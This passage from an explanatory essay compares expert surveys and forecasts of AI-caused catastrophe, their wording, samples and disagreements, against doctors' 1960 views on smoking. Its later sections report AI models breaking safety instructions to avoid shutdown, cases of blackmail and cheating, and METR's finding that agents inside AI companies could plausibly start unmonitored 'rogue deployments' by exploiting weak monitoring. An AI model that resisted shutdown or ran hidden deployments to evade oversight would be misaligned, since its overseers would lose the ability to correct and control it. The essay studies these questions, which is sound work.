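This ratio overstates the disagreement because most of the ratio comes from differences between very low estimates. Two people who answer one in a million and one in ten thousand differ by a factor of 100, but both think extinction from AI is very unlikely. Estimates of 1% and 37% differ by only a factor of 37, but the disagreement is much more serious.

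### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is also fairly old. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in October 2025 but collected the answers between 5 and 24 October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied.

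Each researcher received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, and nearly all also answered a fourth question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

| What researchers estimated | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
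| High-level machine intelligence leads to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction | 5% |

The third median is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a particular danger may have made it seem more likely.

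Respondents' answers varied widely around the medians. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The mean answer to the 100-year question was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

Many optimists and pessimists also took the opposite outcome seriously. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

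### Disputes over the wording and the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction. Some also asked researchers to assume that someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

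The assumption can't explain the 5% result, because the three extinction questions did not include it and their medians were at least as high. He was right that it matters, though. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance of anyone building such a system, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, believes the overall risk from it is 1%.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. This omission makes the answers harder to interpret, but it seems less likely to explain why the estimates were high, since researchers' median estimate was higher when the question specified loss of control.

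Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey. AI Impacts has since answered the critics in more detail. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried, the medians would still have been 5%.

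AI Impacts looked separately at people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result. It also casts doubt on whether the result reflects much expertise, because people who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same median answer as everyone else. Dietterich suspected that most respondents had not done a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts largely concedes this and says the forecasts are rough estimates, useful mainly for disproving the idea that nobody in the field is worried.

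Another possibility is that people wrote 5% when they meant something much smaller. Researchers studying forecasts of rare disasters showed one group some examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than the estimates people gave when asked another way. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone thinking of a tiny number would more likely enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right for the median, but it doesn't show how many people would give the same answer after more thought.

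Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could do every occupation that well. The two questions are nearly the same, but the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

The sample is harder to defend than the wording, because 85% of the people invited did not respond. If all of them would have put the risk below 5%, about 8% of all invited researchers would have put it at 5% or above, instead of at least half. Nothing suggests a bias nearly that large. The biases that AI Impacts measured were small and would have shifted the results in different directions. Women, who tended to expect less extreme outcomes, replied at about two thirds of the average rate. People with a first degree from Asia,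 who gave higher estimates of the danger, also replied less often than average.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email.

### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

The University College London team avoided probabilities in its survey. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 of the replies. They report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who began the survey. AI Impacts, whose own survey the team had criticised, puts the rate at 4%, counting only the replies analysed. Both rates are low, and the team, unlike AI Impacts, did not pay participants.

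The team sorted 3,718 written answers about researchers' greatest worry into categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam acknowledges that this figure "doesn't tell the full story". Another 4.0% of the answers were about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, 2.0% were about superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% were about people losing their power or sense of purpose. Some answers belonged to more than one category, so these shares may overlap, but even their sum is only about a tenth. However, the largest category, malicious use, could include fears of catastrophe. Karanam notes that few of the researchers who worried about misuse described what they had in mind, so fears of engineered pandemics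 and of email fraud could both be counted there.

The result does not contradict the 2023 survey. Researchers can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already happening. The London survey is evidence of which dangers researchers worry about, but it provides very little evidence of how likely they think each one is.

### The forecasts and surveys of 2026

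The newest detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same kinds of people repeatedly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's AI experts about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The experts answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

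| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, these experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Half of that risk comes after 2050, so they were not mainly predicting a disaster in the next few years. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

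These medians don't show how far apart the experts were. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the panel's earlier forecasts, attributes roughly half of the total variation across all its questions to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

The overall risk also depends on how likely each scenario is. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier round gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario lies between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is between

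0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% ≈ 3.8%

and

0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 10% ≈ 7.8%

This is only a rough guide, because it combines averages from one round with medians from another. One reader also argued that the announcement had misreported the answers about the scenarios. Experts might now give rapid progress a higher probability. In September 2026 Axios pointed out that in a year AI had become far more autonomous and far better at hacking and speeding up AI research.

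University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports on another survey, which asked 272 experts from industry, academia, government and community groups about several dangers separately. It was a Delphi study, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own, so the method encourages agreement. MIT Sloan, whose researchers helped to run it, describes the catastrophic risks as far above the levels people usually tolerate. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) adds that the experts thought some precautions could make the harms less severe, but still put the chances of those harms above 10%. The figures for different risks can't simply be added up, because one disaster could belong under several headings.

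The highest estimates come from people who work on preventing catastrophe. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was from 5% to 95%.

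These people probably chose their careers because they thought the danger was large, so their median is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. Although they had read many of the same arguments and knew one another's work, nine of them put the chance at 70% or higher and a quarter put it at about 14% or lower. Some of this disagreement may come from the wording. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

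Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is another example of how much survey results depend on who replies. Three quarters of its forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence. Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community. Depending on which group a report quoted, it could claim that most experts see a serious danger or that most do not.

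### Why the figures cannot be lined up

The main results look like rival measurements of the same thing, but the teams asked about different outcomes.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI authors, October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 100 years or none | Median 5% or 10% |
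| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| Forecasting panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |
| National security professionals, 2026 | AI kills at least 10 million people | 2050 | 40% gave at least 5% |

The last row, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a share of people instead of a median. Ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of humanity.

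Extinction and the death of 10% of humanity are easier to compare. Nobody should think sudden extinction is more likely than the death of more than 10% of humanity, because it would count as both. But the 2023 survey counts permanent AI control as a catastrophe even if nobody is killed, and the panel's question doesn't. Some people fear that outcome more than mass death, so answers to the two questions could differ in either direction.

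One imaginary expert could give all of the following answers for the period to 2100 without contradiction:

- 1% for extinction
- 4% for extinction or permanent disempowerment
- 6% for the death of more than 10% of humanity
- 12% for the same number of deaths if AI progress is rapid
- 20% for a disaster that kills 10 million people

If five newspapers each reported one of these figures, their readers might think that five experts strongly disagreed. Some of the apparent disagreement between surveys likewise comes from differences in their questions and deadlines. Such differences can't explain the disagreement within surveys, since everyone in the February survey answered the same question with the same deadline.

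### The same answers as a yes-or-no question

The doctors who disagreed about smoking gave opinions, while AI researchers gave probabilities, so comparing them requires putting their answers in the same form. A researcher's probability can be turned into a yes or a no by comparing it with a threshold, such as 10%. The 1960 poll of American doctors suits this comparison because most of those doctors, like most of the AI researchers who answered in 2023, had not studied the question closely.

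| Question | Who answered | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is smoking a major cause of lung cancer? | American doctors, 1960 | About 33% |
| Is there at least a 10% chance that advanced AI leads to an outcome as bad as extinction? | AI authors, 2023 | 38% to 51% |
| Is the chance at least 5%? | AI authors, 2023 | At least 50% |

When both groups are polled as practitioners, AI researchers look no more divided than the doctors, and rather more worried, so the usual contrast between them disappears. In 1960, most doctors did not yet call cigarettes a major cause of lung cancer, and a smoker who waited until they did would have waited too long.

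But a threshold other than 10% can give a very different result. The share of researchers who think catastrophe is more likely than not must be much smaller. The mean answer to the 100-year question was 14.4%, so at most about 29% of researchers can have answered 50% or higher. A larger share would have pushed the mean above 14.4% even if everyone else had answered zero.

The doctors' answers would also have depended on the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 33 of 100 doctors were 95% sure that smoking was a major cause, 40 thought there was a 40% chance, and 27 thought there was a 20% chance. Then 33 would say yes if a pollster asked whether smoking was a major cause, but all 100 would if the pollster asked whether there was at least a 10% chance that it was. A fair comparison would set the AI researchers' 38% to 51% against the share of doctors who saw at least a 10% chance,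 but nobody asked doctors that question.

The doctors' and researchers' answers also mean different things. A doctor who said in 1960 that smoking causes cancer thought cigarettes were already killing people, while a researcher who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen. The researcher's estimate also depends on what people do next, whereas the doctor's view did not depend on how many patients would quit. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Such a forecaster might consider AI extremely dangerous and still give a low probability.

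The recast figures therefore count against the argument that AI researchers must be more divided than doctors were about a hazard that turned out to be real. They are not evidence that the researchers are right, because AI has no equivalent of the large smoking studies.

### What most AI experts agree on

Most experts reject both extremes. At least half of the AI authors saw a 5% or greater chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. In the London survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite another team's survey of 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, and 0.2% were indifferent.

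Experts agree more about smaller disasters than about human extinction. The 2026 panel estimated the chance of an event before the end of 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about such an event, although they had been far less worried than experts about extinction in 2022. Both groups most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

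AI experts also agree about many harms far less severe than extinction. More than half of the AI authors thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was justified about AI spreading misinformation, strengthening authoritarian governments and making inequality worse. From the London team's list of possible harms, researchers most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three that the British public had picked.

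AI experts agree on some policy questions. Grace and colleagues found broad support for prioritising research on reducing AI's risks more than it is now. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts shared the public's wish for more regulation. The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 gave a similar reason for asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. More than half of the researchers in the survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 went further and favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

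## Why AI experts disagree, and whether evidence is narrowing the gap

AI experts may disagree about the risk of catastrophe because some have never studied the subject, because they start from different assumptions about how the world changes, or because they see different evidence in their work. Teaching them about the subject should bring their estimates closer together if the first explanation is right, but it won't help much if the disagreement comes from the other two. Researchers have looked for evidence of all three explanations, mostly in small groups of people.

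### Do the sceptics know less?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew several terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

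Respondents also rated nine statements about AI, and Field found that certain answers tended to go together. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool and thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The second group knew more of the safety terms. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

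Many of Field's respondents had mixed opinions, although he describes two distinct worldviews. About 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Correlations between answers don't show that experts fall into two camps, just as height and weight are correlated even though most people are near the middle on both.

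The link between knowledge and concern was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). Some of that correlation may be due to AI safety researchers, who knew the terms because of their work. The sample included at most ten of them, most from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

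Field ran a small experiment to find out whether reading makes people worried or worried people read more. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, so worried people could not choose the alarming ones. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, so the result can't show what months of study would do.

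Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The 2023 survey of AI authors is evidence against this, because people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The safety researchers Field studied knew slightly less than their colleagues about some standard machine learning methods, yet they were more confident that existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists. A sceptical engineer could reasonably reply that worry comes from unfamiliarity with machine learning.

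### Eight weeks of argument

A much longer exercise gives a better test of whether knowledge closes the gap. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what the Forecasting Research Institute called an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

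The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century. Everyone then argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. On the call, each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

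At the start of the project, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the worried participants. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave political reasons. Governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and this change in attitudes would have happened without the project.

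At the end, the organisers asked everyone to list the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other's case largely matched what the other group had written. This is fairly good evidence that the sceptics knew the other side's arguments. But some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without fully understanding it.

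The project defined "existential catastrophe" narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This left out a future in which AI takes permanent control but lets people live. One reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes worth fearing. But the definition can't explain the whole gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group's median forecast was 32% and the sceptical group's was 1%.

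### What the two groups disagreed about

The sceptics expected AI to become powerful. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics also did not expect things to go well for ever. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people's lives miserable on average.

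| When one of these outcomes first happens | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The two groups nearly agree about the next thousand years, so part of their disagreement is about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that companies and governments might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems widely. Participants in both groups said they had little confidence in forecasts about the distant future, so their agreement there deserves limited weight.

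They also disagreed about what a powerful AI would want. One sceptic asked why an AI would bother to hunt down every human, when people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but have never tried to exterminate them all. A worried participant answered that an AI might wipe people out as a side effect of taking energy and materials for huge construction projects. Most extinctions caused by humans have also been side effects. The median worried participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The two groups were much closer on misuse. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI in ways that made life much worse, and the worried group gave 2%.

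Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Either group could look up both patterns in the historical record, but they disagreed about which one AI resembles, and eight weeks of discussion did not settle the question.

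### Inside and outside the laboratories

Some experts also see evidence that others don't. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked for leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason they gave was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner, and the second most common was that laws and institutions would not keep up.

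Most people at the companies saw a fairly clear path to AI that does AI research. Academics more often expected obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome, and were more doubtful that AI progress would suddenly explode. A PhD student thought current language models could brainstorm easy ideas but not produce ones that change a field. Sixteen interviews contained technical reasons to doubt an explosion, but at least 11 of those interviewees must still have ranked automated research among the worst risks.

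Each side had an explanation for the other's opinion. A former AI company researcher said that people inside the companies remembered what the systems could do two years earlier and which arguments from that time had turned out to be false. A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise look uninformed. Another academic said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics answered that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at these companies, which would make company staff more confident even if they learned nothing new at work.

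The interviews can't show which explanation matters most. The researchers invited 182 people, found some of them through personal contacts, and did not sample at random. One researcher coded the themes alone, and an AI model helped sort the answers into categories. But if company staff do have better evidence, outsiders may find it hard to check. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use. By contrast, a family doctor in the 1950s who saw one lung cancer death every few years could still read Doll and Hill's figures in a journal.

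### Whose forecasts were better?

An outsider who can't judge the arguments might look at who has been right so far. The 2022 tournament was partly designed for this, and its 169 participants made many forecasts that could be checked within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

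Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
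| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results favour the experts over the superforecasters, and the experts had also given much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. On the Olympiad, the experts gave the true outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which explains all four results, so they shouldn't be counted as four independent pieces of evidence.

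The experts did worse on green technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to fall to $3.50 a kilogram but was $7.50. Perhaps people who study a technology expect it to advance quickly, which would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture.

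Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Most important for AI risk, the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long term than the less accurate ones, so siding with the best forecasters would not settle the argument. This is weak evidence that accuracy on these questions is unrelated to being right about extinction, since 38 questions on several subjects may be too few to reveal a modest link. But the results do remove a better track record as a reason to prefer the superforecasters' low figures.

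### Agreement about progress

Forecasters have since changed their minds, mostly in one direction. In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. It asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who replied both times.

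The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved nearly twice as far, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than that.

On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected the record at that success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before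 the survey closed.

So evidence has narrowed the gap over how capable and important AI will be. People who agree about that can still disagree about the danger, as the sceptics and the worried did in 2023, when both groups thought powerful AI was very likely this century. In the same 2026 survey, about 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Forecasters have come to agree on the equivalent of how fast cigarette sales are rising, but they still need evidence about harm comparable to the lung cancer figures.

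### How each side reads misbehaving systems

The closest thing to such figures comes from tests in which AI systems misbehave. The United Nations panel recorded experiments in which models broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Worried people think this looks like instrumental convergence. Sceptics can answer, as Barnett and his colleagues did about blackmail and cheating, that such behaviour is rare and resembles ordinary human misconduct.

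The participants in the 2023 collaboration had predicted how results like these would affect their views. The worried group thought it 65% likely that there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing convergent goals in different fields by 2030, and the sceptics thought it 14% likely. But the median person in each group said this would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. One worried participant thought such behaviour was easy to demonstrate, while one sceptic thought a demonstration would just mean people would not trust AI to act on its own. If the participants predicted their own reactions accurately, laboratory experiments of this kind were never likely to narrow their disagreement.

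A 2026 finding from METR is harder to dismiss as the product of an artificial test. METR's staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to private information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). They looked for "rogue deployments", the term in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for groups of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

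The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* gives a worried reading of this. It points out that the agents have broad permissions and work on the research that will produce the next generation of models, while the monitoring meant to catch them has weaknesses they could exploit. It also includes METR's caveats that the agents could not take over directly and lacked the judgement and reliability to keep a rogue deployment going through a serious investigation. But METR warned that the agents' ability, motive and opportunity could all increase significantly within months.

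A sceptic in the 2023 project had already outlined a reply to a stronger finding than METR's. The sceptic argued that AI might have the relevant abilities in a "Yes, but only barely" form, that having them would not mean using them to harm anyone, and that the discovery would probably lead people to build better safeguards. This reply also applies to METR's finding, and the point about safeguards is a good one as long as people do respond. But the same reply would apply to a somewhat worse finding next year, and a sceptic who uses it each time should be able to say what finding would be bad enough to change their view.

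### What would move each side

Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants to do that. The two groups proposed about 250 questions that would have answers by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 short forecasting questions, and participants studied four of these in more depth. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the median estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 after some of these events. The groups' initial estimates were 0.1% and 25%.

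| Event by 2030 | Sceptics would say | Worried group would say |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off | 1% | 25% |
| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 1% | 20% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1% | 28% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.2% | 40% |
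| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical way to give AI the goals its makers intend | 0.1% | 2% |
| Companies' yearly investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 0.05% | 10% |

Small differences between these estimates mean little. One question was about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. The worried group's median estimate after such events was 37% in one version of the question and 17% in a version they had more time to consider.

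The larger differences show that different news would change each group's views. Sceptics would react to AI doing something dangerous, while the worried group would react most to good news about controlling it. Even the events that alarmed the sceptics most would raise their risk estimate only to around 1%, ten times where it began but still far below the other group's. The sceptics still take a risk of that size seriously, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

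Of all the questions with answers due by 2030, the first in the table did most to reduce the disagreement. Two participants, whom the organisers call Blake and Yael, show how. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers found the dangerous abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If they hadn't by the end of 2030, Yael would fall to 19.4%, Blake would barely move, and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining their forecasts gives the discovery a 22% chance, so the gap they should expect is

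0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%. Most of the reduction would come from the case in which nothing happens, when Yael would be reassured but Blake would learn nothing.

No question could have been expected to change the sceptics' estimates much more. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance of learning something by 2030 that would raise the estimate to 1%. That possibility alone contributes 20% × 1% = 0.2%, so the estimate should already be at least 0.2%. People who are nearly certain can't expect to change their minds, though they may still be surprised. The median sceptic gave only a 1% chance to testers finding that AI could copy itself, gather resources and escape shutdown. METR's 2026 finding seems to fall short of that,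 because the agents could not have withstood a serious investigation. But a sceptic who gave a 1% chance in 2023 to testers finding all three abilities should probably give a higher one now.

The disagreement between company staff and academics is easier to test. Field and colleagues asked what would change people's minds about AI doing AI research, and 22 of the 25 interviews contain answers. A professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without an error. The PhD student who doubted that language models could have important ideas said that a new training method that worked on a large model would be persuasive, and expected one within a year or two. Another researcher would be impressed by an AI that trained a smaller model with very little human help. Anyone with access can check whether these things have happened, so experts should be able to agree about them. Experts who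 agree that they have all happened can still disagree about whether the resulting AI will be safe.

### Disagreements that may have no test

Some events would raise some people's estimates of the risk and lower others'. Ten of the 2023 participants said catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. To some, such growth would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, and to others that people had learned to control it. The worried group was split six to five. Even discovering that AI could escape shutdown would have reassured some worried participants, because it would mean that testers were catching the problem in time. A result that people on the same side interpret in opposite ways won't settle their disagreement with the other side.

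Participants also disagreed about whom to believe. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would lower its estimate from 25% to 6% if three of the five named safety researchers halved theirs, while most sceptics would ignore the news. In 1962, the Surgeon General avoided this problem by letting the tobacco industry strike names off the list of possible committee members. A similar process might work for AI, but the committee would still need evidence to review.

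The disagreement over whether to trust long chains of reasoning may be easier to test on subjects other than AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the worried group trusts such reasoning in general or makes an exception for a favourite idea. Another thought the group had to rely on it, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point to the past. Rosenberg and colleagues propose studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts on other subjects. The results would be useful, but an argument about AI can be right even if most arguments like it are wrong.

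Many of the tournament's remaining questions will be answered in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters thought this 1% likely and experts 9%. By 2030 it should be clearer who understood the pace of AI better, but the institute leaves open how much that should count towards estimates for 2100. The worried group could be right about every question due in 2030 and still be wrong about what goals a powerful AI would have. A sceptic who expects humans to stay in charge until 2450 could get most of those questions wrong without having to give up that date.

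## Who gained from doubt, and who gains from alarm

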